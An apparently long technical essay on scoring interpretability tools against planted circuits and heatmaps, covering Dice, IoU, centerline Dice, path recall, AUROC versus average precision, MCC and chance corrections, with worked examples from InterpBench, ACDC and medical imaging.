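Dice penalizes a missed planted edge more than a spurious one, even though it is commonly described as symmetric. Its formula gives false positives and false negatives the same weight, but each miss also removes a true positive. Reinke and colleagues show the effect with two outlines, one a layer of pixels too small and the other a layer too large. For a square of 10 × 10 pixels, the smaller outline has a Dice score of 0.78 and the larger one 0.82. They note that whether an outline is too small or too large can be very important in radiotherapy.

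The preference also changes how a tool should behave if its developer wants a high score. Dice is 2TP divided by the summed sizes of the two sets. Adding an edge that has a probability p of being planted raises the expected numerator by 2p and the denominator by 1. The score therefore improves on average if:

$$p > \frac{D}{2}$$

At a Dice score of 0.6, the tool gains from returning any edge with more than a 30% chance of being right, even if the edge is probably wrong. The threshold is the same for IoU, and the same reasoning applies to pixels. A developer who chooses a heatmap's cutoff by maximizing Dice will usually include some pixels that are probably background.

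The F-beta score lets the experimenter set the relative cost of the two errors:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,TP}{(1 + \beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}$$

A β of 1 gives Dice. Values above 1 make misses more expensive, and values below 1 make extra edges more expensive:

| Score | 50 of 100 edges missed | 50 wrong edges added |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Dice (β = 1) | 0.67 | 0.80 |
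| F-beta, β = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

With β = 0.5, the short answer scores higher. The choice of β can reverse a ranking, so the experimenter should fix it before seeing any results, based on what the user will do with the edges.

A single overlap score doesn't show whether a tool's errors are mostly misses or false additions. *Beyond Volume Overlap* (Velasquez, Puyol-Antón and Arbeláez, 2026) examined a model that outlines coronary arteries in heart scans and had an average Dice score of 0.81 on 200 test cases. The paper also matched points on the predicted and true vessel surfaces, accepting a match only within the radius of the local vessel. The model missed a median of 22,124 points and added 14,972, and misses outnumbered additions in 72.5% of cases. This happened even though Dice, which favors large answers, was part of the model's training objective, so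 the metric's preference doesn't guarantee that a tool will give large answers.

### Covering edges or finding every mechanism

Sometimes an experimenter plants several mechanisms and wants to know whether a tool finds them all. Suppose there are three, with 80, 10 and 10 edges, and none of the tools returns a wrong edge:

| Tool | Edges found in each mechanism | Dice | Average recall per mechanism |
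|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 0, 0 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| B | 60, 10, 10 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| C | 40, 10, 10 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Tools A and B tie on Dice although A misses two mechanisms completely. Tool C finds part of every mechanism but scores below A. If each mechanism can produce the behavior on its own, a researcher who disables only what tool A found will see the behavior continue.

Reinke and colleagues place this error in their first category, the wrong type of problem. In their example, an algorithm that outlines one of three structures very accurately gets a higher Dice score than one that finds all three roughly. Velasquez and colleagues found that the model missed 39.5% of the surface of the thinnest coronary artery branches and 4.5% of the surface of the thickest. The thinnest branches hold only 1.2% of the total vessel volume, so a segmentation that left them all out but was otherwise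 perfect would have a Dice score of 0.994.

In imaging, the remedy is to count objects. The evaluator matches each predicted object to a reference object by a rule, such as an IoU above 0.5, and then calculates precision and recall over objects. This works for heatmaps if the planted patches are well separated. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on repairing broken vessels in segmentations, uses a related score, ccDice, which applies the Dice principle to connected pieces instead of single voxels (3D pixels).

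Circuits are harder. Planted mechanisms usually meet at the network's input and output, so they form one connected piece, and most tools return one undivided set of edges. An evaluator can still check what share of each planted mechanism the tool found, as the last column of the table does, but can't say how many false mechanisms it reported. Two precautions help:

- Report edge precision next to the recall for each mechanism. Otherwise a tool that returns the whole network finds everything. Reinke and colleagues describe the same trick in object detection, where a very loose matching rule rewards huge boxes.
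- Leave out edges that mechanisms share. If two 10-edge mechanisms have six edges in common, a tool that finds only one of them already has 60% of the other.

### A chain with one missing link

Suppose a planted circuit is a chain of 20 edges from the input to the output. A tool that returns 19 of these edges and no others has an IoU of 0.95 and a Dice score of 0.97, but its answer contains no path from input to output, so the circuit it describes could not carry the signal.

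Blood vessels raise the same difficulty. Shit, Paetzold and colleagues (2020), in *clDice*, note that someone could read a missing piece of vessel in a brain scan as a stroke, while a small error in the vessel's radius makes no difference to the diagnosis. Their *centerline Dice*, or clDice, therefore compares center lines. It first thins the predicted mask V_P and the reference mask V_L to skeletons, S_P and S_L, which run along the middle of each vessel. It then calculates how much of each skeleton lies inside the other mask:

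$$T_{\text{prec}} = \frac{|S_P \cap V_L|}{|S_P|} \qquad T_{\text{sens}} = \frac{|S_L \cap V_P|}{|S_L|}$$

The first falls when the prediction includes false branches, and the second falls when it misses real ones. Centerline Dice is their harmonic mean.

Suppose a vessel has a trunk 10 pixels wide and 100 long, and a side branch 1 pixel wide and 50 long. A segmentation with a perfect trunk and no branch has a Dice score of 0.98. A segmentation that includes the branch but draws the trunk only 6 pixels wide has a Dice score of 0.76. Centerline Dice reverses the order: the first segmentation scores 0.80, because it misses a third of the reference skeleton, and the second scores 1.

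Centerline Dice barely reacts to a short gap. If a vessel's skeleton is 100 pixels long and the prediction has a one-pixel break in the middle, the score is 0.995. Shit and colleagues prove that their measure guarantees the right topology, meaning the same pattern of connections and loops, but only when the score is exactly 1 on both the vessels and the background. A prediction that scores 0.99 therefore isn't necessarily better connected than one that scores 0.95.

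Later work shows the same limit. *MS-DKC* (2026), a framework for designing medical segmentation models, warns that a model can improve its centerline Dice while breaking the vessels into more pieces. In *ContextLoss* (2025), a model trained without regard to topology had the best centerline Dice on one set of brain vessels, but the other topology metrics did not rank it first. The paper suggests that thin three-dimensional vessels may distort the predicted skeleton. When Velasquez and colleagues retrained their model to recover missing branches, the error in the number of separate pieces fell by about a third, from 6.1 to 4.1, while centerline Dice rose only from 0.862 to 0.871.

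Reinke and colleagues describe centerline Dice as a connectivity measure. *A plug-and-play framework for curvilinear structure segmentation* (2024) treats it as a measure of geometry and uses Betti numbers for connectivity, which count the separate pieces and the loops. The second description fits the calculation better. But Betti numbers compare only totals, so a prediction that loses one real piece and adds a false one still has the right number of pieces.

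Centerline Dice does not help with circuits because it is the same as ordinary Dice there. An edge has no width, so thinning a set of edges leaves it unchanged, and the two skeleton scores become ordinary precision and recall.

### What a path score for circuits would need

Researchers who reconstruct road maps have faced a closer equivalent, since a road network is already a graph. They haven't agreed on a score. *Persistent Homology with Improved Locality Information for more Effective Delineation* (2021) found five connectivity metrics in use and reported all of them. Two of these compare routes instead of single links. The average path length similarity from *SpaceNet* (2018), a series of satellite-mapping competitions, compares the shortest routes between pairs of places in the two maps. In one example, removing 30 edges lengthens a route from 948 to 1,027 meters, an error of 8%.

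Shortest-path length would be a poor guide in a transformer because the residual stream allows a direct edge from input to output. If an answer wrongly includes that edge, its shortest path is one step long whatever else it contains. A circuit score has to measure whether the planted paths survive rather than whether any path connects input to output.

Citraro, Koziński and Fua (2019), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Road Network Reconstructions*, propose a score that gives partial credit for a broken path. They imagine picking two random points on a true path π and calculate the probability that the reconstruction still connects them. If the breaks leave connected segments s with lengths l(s), the probability is:

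$$P_\pi = \frac{\sum_{s} l(s)^2}{l(\pi)^2}$$

For the 20-edge chain, losing the eleventh edge leaves segments of 10 and 9 edges and a score of (100 + 81) / 400 = 0.45. Losing the last edge leaves one segment of 19 and a score of 0.90. This difference makes sense for road maps, because most trips remain possible when only the end of a road is missing. But a circuit needs a complete path from input to output, and either break removes it, so a metric for circuits has to fix the endpoints at the input and output.

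With fixed endpoints, we can define *path recall* as the share of planted input-to-output paths that the tool's answer contains in full, and *path precision* as the share of input-to-output paths in the answer that are planted. Suppose the input feeds component A, A feeds four heads, all four feed component B, and B feeds the output. This circuit has ten edges and four paths.

| Error in the tool's answer | Edge precision | Edge recall | Path precision | Path recall |
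|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the edge from the input to A | 1 | 0.90 | undefined | 0 |
| Misses the edge from A to one head | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Adds an edge that leads nowhere | 0.91 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds a direct edge from A to B | 0.91 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

The path scores distinguish a missing bottleneck from a missing side route, and a harmless dead end from a false shortcut. They can also match heads and layers by their fixed labels, which avoids a problem in road evaluation. Road evaluators have to decide which reconstructed road corresponds to which real one, and Citraro and colleagues show that older path scores miss errors because they match several roads to the same one.

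Path scores reintroduce size dependence, this time through path length. A circuit with ten layers of four heads between an input node and an output node, where each node connects to every node in the next layer, has 152 edges but more than a million paths, each 11 edges long. A program can count the paths without listing them by adding up, layer by layer, the number that reach each node. If a tool misses a random 10% of the edges, the expected share of intact paths is about 0.9¹¹, or 0.31. With paths of three edges, the same miss rate leaves 0.73, so long circuits would score much worse than short ones even when the tool finds the same share of edges.

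A more basic difficulty is that circuits, unlike roads, perform calculations, so path recall can't show how much a missing path matters. If a component computes XOR from two inputs, losing either path ruins the output, but if the two paths are backups for each other, losing one changes nothing. Path recall is 0.5 in both cases. Scoring them differently requires the planted program. The experimenter has that program for a compiled network or one from InterpBench, and could check, for each variable, whether the tool's answer includes every input the calculation requires.

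Current benchmarks don't go this far. Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit for indirect object identification so they could grade tools against it, but their score measures only whether each tool ranks the planted edges above the others.

### Edges that matter and edges that don't

Overlap scores give every element the same weight. Suppose 10 of 100 planted edges produce nearly all of the behavior. A tool that finds the other 90 and reports no false edges gets a Dice score of 0.95, even though it misses most of what explains the behavior. A tool that instead misses 10 of the minor edges gets the same score.

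A heatmap can also get a higher IoU by missing the pixels that distinguish two classes. If one class of images shows the letter P and the other shows an R in the same place, only the R's leg distinguishes the two classes. If the reference is the whole R and the leg makes up a fifth of its pixels, a heatmap that marks only the leg gets an IoU of 0.20, while one that marks only the rest of the letter gets 0.80.

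In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show how unevenly importance can be spread across a circuit's edges in real language models. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task: after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should produce D. They varied only how common the prompts' tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, which suggests a shared mechanism. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

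Repeated searches with tokens from the same group also returned different edges, so some of the variation came from the search itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers that used separate components for two rules, and the tests did detect it.

If most of a circuit's edges are dispensable, overlap scores would mostly measure those edges. If two 100-edge circuits share only a core of 40 edges, their IoU is 40 / 160 = 0.25, even if the core accounts for almost all of each circuit's performance. Planted circuits may contain fewer dispensable edges, since the experimenter chose each part for a purpose, but InterpBench's spam detector shows that this is not guaranteed.

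An obvious remedy is to weight each edge by its effect, w, on the output when ablated. Applied to IoU, this fails in a way that is easy to overlook. Edges outside a well-planted circuit have almost no effect, so their weights are close to zero and false positives cost nothing. A tool that returns the entire network then gets a nearly perfect score. The weights are safe only in recall:

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{planted edges found}} w}{\sum_{\text{all planted edges}} w}$$

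Ordinary precision, reported separately, then penalizes the extra edges. If the 10 important edges in the example above have 90% of the total weight and the other 90 share the rest equally, the tool that misses the important edges has a weighted recall of 0.10. The tool that misses 10 of the others has a weighted recall of about 0.99.

The weights depend on how the experimenter measures them. If two edges back each other up, each seems to have no effect when ablated alone, because the other takes over. Ablating both reveals their combined importance but not how to divide it between them. If either edge is enough to produce the behavior, one solution is to give the pair a single weight and credit a tool for finding either one.

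## Chance level and class imbalance in ranking scores

Dice, IoU and path recall are each computed on one fixed answer, but most circuit-finding tools can give many. ACDC, for example, returns a small circuit when the threshold for keeping an edge is high and a large one when it is low. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, ACDC found nine attention heads at a threshold of 0.0575, all of them in the hand-made circuit. At 0.004, it kept 443 edges and included several heads outside that circuit. An overlap score at either setting therefore depends on the choice of threshold as well as the tool.

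Conmy and colleagues therefore graded each tool over its whole range of settings. For ACDC, they varied the threshold. For subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components, they varied the penalty for keeping many of them. For HISP, which ranks components by estimated importance, they varied how many to keep. At each setting they calculated recall and the *false positive rate*, FP / (FP + TN), which is the share of edges outside the reference that the tool returned. Plotting recall against this rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the *AUROC*. Gupta and colleagues later adopted AUROC for InterpBench, as did Mueller and colleagues for MIB.

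### Two ways to grade a ranking

Lowering a threshold selects more edges, in ranked order. Suppose a tool ranks eight edges, and the three planted ones come first, third and sixth. The ROC curve moves up one step at each planted edge and right one step at each of the others. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the share of planted-unplanted pairs in which the tool ranks the planted edge higher. The planted edge in first place ranks above all five unplanted edges, the one in third place above four, and the one in sixth place above two. The tool therefore orders 11 of the 15 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.73.

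*Average precision* is calculated from the same list by taking the precision down to each planted edge and averaging the results. Here the values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and their mean is 0.72. Average precision estimates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

For a network with n planted edges and N others, let f_i be the number of wrong edges that the tool ranks above the i-th planted edge. Then:

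$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f_i}{N} \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f_i}{i + f_i}$$

Both scores fall when wrong edges rank above planted ones. AUROC divides the number of these wrong edges by the total number of wrong edges in the network, while average precision divides it by the number of edges the tool has returned so far. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved the same relation for classifiers in general.

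The two scores also have different chance levels. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 in any network, but its average precision is roughly the prevalence, the share of candidates that belong to the reference. In an example from *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a software package for planting features in artificial time series, the planted window covers 30 of 100 time steps, so a random heatmap would have an average precision of about 0.30. In a network where 1% of the edges are planted, an average precision of 0.30 would be 30 times the chance level.

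### Wrong edges at the top, inert edges at the bottom

Suppose an experimenter plants 100 of a network's 10,000 edges, and a tool ranks 500 wrong edges first, then all 100 planted ones, then the rest. Each planted edge has 500 of the 9,900 wrong edges above it, so the AUROC is 1 − 500/9,900 = 0.949. The top 100 edges include no planted ones, so their IoU with the planted set is zero. The average precision is 0.089, because precision rises only from 1/501 at the first planted edge to 100/600 at the last.

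An experimenter might enlarge the network by adding 90,000 inert edges, which the tool ranks last. Or the larger network might have ten edges like each existing wrong one, spread through the ranking in the same way.

| Network | AUROC | Average precision | Average precision / prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 10,000 edges | 0.949 | 0.089 | 9 |
| With 90,000 inert edges ranked last | 0.995 | 0.089 | 89 |
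| With ten of each wrong edge | 0.949 | 0.010 | 10 |

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) lists invariance to class proportions among AUROC's advantages. The bottom row of the table shows this invariance, but AUROC stays the same only if the added edges are as hard to rank as the existing ones. Adding inert edges, which are easy to rank, raises AUROC to nearly 1 even though the tool's first 600 answers don't change.

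The last column shows a common correction, dividing AUPRC by prevalence. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests probes that detect a language model's faulty tool calls, uses it to compare models with different error rates. The correction works for the bottom row, where the result is close to the original 9. With inert edges, though, it makes the tool look ten times better, reintroducing the problem that plain average precision avoids.

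Compiled networks have many inert edges because most of their weights are zero. These edges carry nothing, so they have no effect under any ablation, and a tool that measures effects ranks them at the bottom. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with zero ablation on two Tracr networks, it had an AUROC of 1 on both. We would expect this result if every edge outside the circuit is inert, which makes the test easy.

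InterpBench probably has a milder form of the same problem, since its strictness loss trains components with no role to have almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on the compiled and trained versions of their 16 main tasks. Edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled version for 11 of the 16. They suggest that circuits in the trained networks are harder to find, but inert edges could account for some of the difference.

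Inert edges do less harm when researchers compare tools on a single network. If every tool ranks them last, each score's distance from 1 shrinks by the same factor, so the scores move closer together but the tools stay in the same order. For example, scores of 0.95 and 0.90 become about 0.995 and 0.990 if the factor is ten. Averages over several networks are less reliable, because a mistake counts for less in a network with more inert edges.

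### The case for AUROC

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is the better score whenever positives are rare. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that the case against ROC curves rests on a misinterpretation.

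McDermott and colleagues consider a tool that corrects one mistake by swapping a planted edge with the wrong edge ranked directly above it. In the 10,000-edge network, any such swap raises the AUROC by 1/(100 × 9,900), or about 0.000001. The gain in average precision depends on where the swap happens. Moving the first planted edge from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.005, while moving the hundredth from rank 600 to rank 599 adds 0.000003. The choice between the scores therefore depends on whether errors near the top matter more, which the rarity of planted edges alone doesn't determine.

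We can compare two tools on this network. Tool A, described above, ranks 500 wrong edges first and then all 100 planted ones. Tool B ranks 90 planted edges first and the other 10 below every wrong edge.

| Tool | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.949 | 0.089 |
| B | 0.900 | 0.901 |

A researcher who can study only 100 edges by hand should choose B. Someone who has to rule out any other contribution to the behavior may prefer A, because its first 600 edges include the entire circuit, while B's last planted edges come at the end of the list. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are a serious problem or when no particular use is planned. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem, as when chemists select a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

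Most circuit researchers, like the chemists, want a short list to study. Conmy and colleagues remark that ACDC runs that keep more than 10% of the edges are probably not very important for circuit discovery, yet most of the points on their curves come from these runs. False positive rates above 0.1 take up 90% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, and answers in that range are too large to be of much use. Average precision is therefore more relevant than AUROC for most circuit work, with AUROC reported beside it. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of screening for a rare heart condition, ranks average precision above AUROC for much the same reason. It also warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different prevalence.

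Optimizing for average precision can favor groups in which planted elements are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with 5% and 1% positives and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Choosing by AUPRC improved ranking within the 5% group but worsened it within the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both. Similarly, if a network's planted edges are dense in the late layers and sparse in the early ones, tuning a tool for average precision might improve it mainly in the late layers.

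### What average precision could change in the ACDC results

Conmy and colleagues give enough counts to calculate prevalence for three hand-made circuits. One completes the descriptions of a Python function's arguments (the docstring task) in a four-layer model, and the other two are in GPT-2 Small. Rankings with the same AUROC can have different average precision, so we can calculate average precision for two simple rankings that both have ACDC's published AUROC. In the "late" ranking, every circuit edge comes after the same block of wrong edges, as with tool A. In the "split" ranking, most circuit edges come first and the rest come near the end, as with tool B.

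| Task | Circuit edges / all edges | Prevalence | ACDC's AUROC | Average precision if late | Average precision if split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 37 / 1,377 | 2.7% | 0.982 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Indirect object identification | 1,041 / 32,923 | 3.2% | 0.869 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Greater-than (years) | 262 / 32,923 | 0.8% | 0.853 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

The AUROCs for the two GPT-2 tasks are similar, but on the greater-than task, 0.853 is compatible with a ranking whose top entries are nearly useless. ACDC had the highest AUROC on all three tasks in this setup, followed by subnetwork probing with 0.937, 0.823 and 0.806. The gaps between the two tools are small compared with the range of possible average precisions, so average precision could reverse their order.

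The tools' order depends on what they optimize. The figures above come from runs that kept the circuit's output distribution close to the full model's. When Conmy and colleagues had the tools optimize a task-specific measure instead, such as the difference between the probabilities of right and wrong years, ACDC's AUROC on the greater-than task fell to 0.461, while subnetwork probing scored 0.812 and HISP scored 0.706.

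An AUROC of 0.461 may be below 0.5 partly because of how Conmy and colleagues drew the curves. Testing a tool at a limited number of settings gives separate points, which they joined with "pessimistic" steps that assume all the wrong edges added between two settings come before any of the correct ones. The chance level of 0.5 therefore applies only to a complete ranking. A random tool tested at m evenly spaced settings has an expected area of about m / (2(m + 1)), which is 0.25 for one setting and 0.45 for nine.

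The effect is large for a tool that returns only a single set of edges. Suppose a tool returns 120 edges from the 10,000-edge network and 80 of them are among the 100 planted ones. Pessimistic steps give an AUROC of 0.80, while straight lines give 0.90. The area under the precision-recall curve has the same problem. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026), which grades how well statistical methods recover the known edges of simulated networks, uses straight lines and adds an endpoint with a precision of 1 at zero recall. That rule gives the tool an area of 0.73, while the step sum that defines average precision gives 0.54. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses the step sum because straight lines overestimate the area.

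Errors in the hand-made references affect the two scores differently. *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* (2025) works out how wrong and missing edges in a reference change the scores for link prediction. If a share ν of the reference edges are wrong, and the tool ranks them no higher than other irrelevant edges, the measured AUROC becomes:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - \nu)\,\text{AUROC} + \frac{\nu}{2}$$

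If 10% of the 1,041 edges in the reference for indirect object identification are superfluous, even a perfect tool gets an AUROC of only 0.95 and an average precision of about 0.91. If the reference instead leaves out a tenth of the real circuit, average precision falls to about 0.90, but the AUROC stays at 0.998 because the hundred or so real edges mislabeled as wrong are a tiny share of 32,000. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a hand-made circuit is complete.

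### The 2024 comparison on InterpBench

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues used edge AUROC to compare five methods on their 16 main networks. The first three were ACDC and two versions of subnetwork probing, one that selects nodes and one that selects edges. The fourth, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, for all edges at once. The fifth, EAP with integrated gradients, smooths this estimate by averaging gradients over several points, and they used ten.

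| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size in ACDC's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the probability that ACDC scores higher on a randomly drawn network than the other method does on another randomly drawn network. The calculation is the same as for AUROC, with networks in place of edges, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues count values from 0.56 to 0.64 as small.

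They conclude that ACDC is significantly better than edge-based subnetwork probing, yet the effect size of 0.541 is below their own range for a small effect. The test they name, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, treats the two sets of 16 scores as unrelated and would give a p-value of about 0.7 with this effect size. The published values instead fit a signed-rank test, which compares the two methods on the same network. ACDC's advantage may therefore be consistent but small. A strict correction for the ten pairwise comparisons lowers the cutoff for significance from 0.05 to 0.005. ACDC's lead over edge-based probing would then no longer be significant, though its leads over EAP and node-based probing would be.

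Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC because the difference between them isn't statistically significant, but sixteen networks are too few to show that two methods are equally good.

The way the benchmark's networks were trained may also have affected the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every swap test. This could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing, which both depend on gradients, did worse than ACDC, which ablates edges directly. Integrated gradients seem to avoid the problem. EAP might do better on networks with ordinary training.

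Average precision would probably widen ACDC's lead over node-based probing. Gupta and colleagues score node-based probing on edges by counting an edge as returned if the method selects the nodes at both ends. Suppose the planted circuit is a chain of ten nodes, each in a different layer, with nine edges. A method that selects the right ten nodes returns all 45 possible edges between them, and 36 of those are false positives. In a network of 10,000 edges, its AUROC is still above 0.99, but its average precision is 0.20. InterpBench networks are much smaller, so the gap between the two scores would be narrower. The edge labels for every network are public, so anyone who reruns the methods can calculate both scores.

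### Three grades for one cut

At some point a researcher has to choose a cut and work with the edges above it. In the central example, a cut at 600 edges captures all 100 planted ones and 500 wrong ones. That gives 100 true positives, 500 false positives, no false negatives and 9,400 true negatives. Two new scores use all four counts. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of non-planted edges that the tool correctly leaves out:

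$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP + FN} + \frac{TN}{TN + FP}\right) = \frac{1 + 0.949}{2} = 0.97$$

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones, one for the tool's answer and one for the reference. If the tool returns a of the network's T edges, and b of the T are planted, then:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{T \cdot TP - ab}{\sqrt{ab\,(T - a)(T - b)}} = \frac{10{,}000 \cdot 100 - 600 \cdot 100}{\sqrt{600 \cdot 100 \cdot 9{,}400 \cdot 9{,}900}} = 0.40$$

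The Dice score is 200 / 700 = 0.29. The same answer is nearly perfect by one score and poor by the others.

*Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* describes MCC as the geometric mean of two quantities, informedness and markedness, which explains the gap. Informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, here 0.949. Markedness is precision plus the share of rejected edges that are outside the reference, minus 1, here 0.167. MCC is the square root of their product, 0.40. Balanced accuracy depends only on informedness, so it does not reflect that five in six returned edges are wrong.

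Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer MCC to balanced accuracy, and Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue that it should also replace AUROC. But *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows that MCC is sensitive to imbalance. For example, a tool that finds every planted edge and wrongly returns 5% of the others has a balanced accuracy of 0.975 regardless of how many edges are planted, but its MCC is 0.95 if half of all edges are planted, 0.40 if 1% are, and 0.14 if 0.1% are.

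For sparse circuits, MCC adds little information beyond Dice. As true negatives increasingly outnumber the other outcomes, MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall, while Dice is their harmonic mean. In the example, adding 90,000 inert edges raises MCC only from 0.40 to 0.41 and leaves Dice unchanged, while balanced accuracy rises from 0.975 to 0.997.

### How much overlap chance produces

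A random answer has an expected MCC of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5 whatever the network, but Dice and IoU have no fixed chance level. Suppose a tool picks a edges at random from T, and b of the T are planted. Each pick has a probability b/T of being right, so the expected overlap is ab/T. The expected scores follow:

$$E[\text{Dice}] = \frac{2ab}{T(a+b)} \qquad E[\text{IoU}] \approx \frac{ab/T}{a + b - ab/T}$$

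If the answer is as large as the reference, the expected Dice score is simply the prevalence.

This makes a large difference when researchers switch from heads to edges. The hand-made circuit for indirect object identification includes 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, so 26 random heads would share 4.7 with it on average and have an IoU of about 0.10. The edge version has 1,041 of 32,923 edges, so 1,041 random edges would share 33 with it on average and have an IoU of about 0.016. An IoU of 0.43, the lowest of the three best scores for heads in *CircuitKIT*, is about four times the chance level for heads and would be 27 times the chance level for edges.

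To put the scores on a common scale, an evaluator can subtract the chance level and divide by the largest possible gain over it:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{expected score}}{1 - \text{expected score}}$$

Correcting for chance lowers the IoU of 0.43 to 0.37 for heads and 0.42 for edges. Applying the same correction to Dice gives Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. Kappa equals MCC when the answer and the reference have the same size.

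Dividing an overlap by its chance level, instead of subtracting the chance level, can produce very large numbers. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues extracted two circuits that the language model CodeLlama-13B uses to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True", one for prompts with an instruction and one for prompts with solved examples. The circuits have 1,041 and 1,464 of the model's 3,872,820 edges and share 653. Random sets of these sizes would share 0.39 edges on average, so the overlap is about 1,660 times the chance level (the paper reports over 1,700), while the IoU is 0.35.

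Most of that factor comes from the size of the model. The factor would be 2,645 if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one, whereas for 26 of 144 heads it can't exceed 5.5. The factor also depends on treating every edge as an equally plausible candidate. If only 10,000 of the edges ever affect the output on prompts like these, chance would produce an overlap of 152, and an overlap of 653 would be just over four times that.

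Repeated runs of the same tool provide a stricter comparison. Bhaskar and colleagues ran their method on GPT-2 Small with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks. Across all pairs of runs on the same task, the IoU ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7. If runs on CodeLlama-13B vary as much, an IoU of 0.35 between the two kinds of prompt is only slightly below what the tool's randomness alone could produce.

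## Scoring heatmaps by peak, mass, rank and threshold

A ranking of edges gives only their order, while a heatmap also gives the size of each pixel's attribution. Heatmap scores differ in how much of this information they use. In the formulas below, A_i is the attribution of pixel i, R is the planted region and K is the number of pixels in R. For now, we assume that no attribution is negative.

**Pointing game.** The evaluator checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside R. An image scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, which is the precision of a prediction containing only that pixel. The final score is the average over images.

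**Mass accuracy.** This is the share of the total attribution that lies inside R:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} A_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Mass accuracy is precision with each pixel weighted by its attribution, which is the same as ordinary precision when every pixel is either 0 or 1. The *energy-based pointing game* has the same formula (both are defined in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026), so reporting both metrics adds no information.

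**Rank accuracy** is the share of the K pixels with the highest attribution that lie in R, where K is the number of pixels in R. It equals both precision and recall because the selected set and R are the same size. Clark and colleagues call it "precision".

**Thresholded IoU.** The evaluator keeps the pixels above a cutoff and computes their IoU with R. This score penalizes both missed pixels and false additions. If the cutoff keeps exactly K pixels, the IoU is r / (2 − r), where r is the rank accuracy, so both scores order heatmaps of the same image identically.

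Karagoz and colleagues add a version of the pointing game that raises each attribution to a power α:

$$\text{soft pointing game} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} A_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_i A_i^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 1, the score is mass accuracy. As α grows, the highest pixel outweighs all the others, and the score approaches the ordinary pointing game.

### Five heatmaps of one planted patch

The table scores five constructed heatmaps for a 224 × 224 pixel image with a planted patch of 32 × 32. The patch covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels, so its prevalence is 0.02. Tied pixels are ranked in random order, and the last column keeps every pixel whose attribution is at least half the maximum.

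| Heatmap | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | IoU at half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lit pixel inside the patch | 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| The same value everywhere | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 in the patch, 1 elsewhere | 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 in the patch, 1,024 at one outside pixel, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Equal values in four square cells, each covering a quarter of the patch | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

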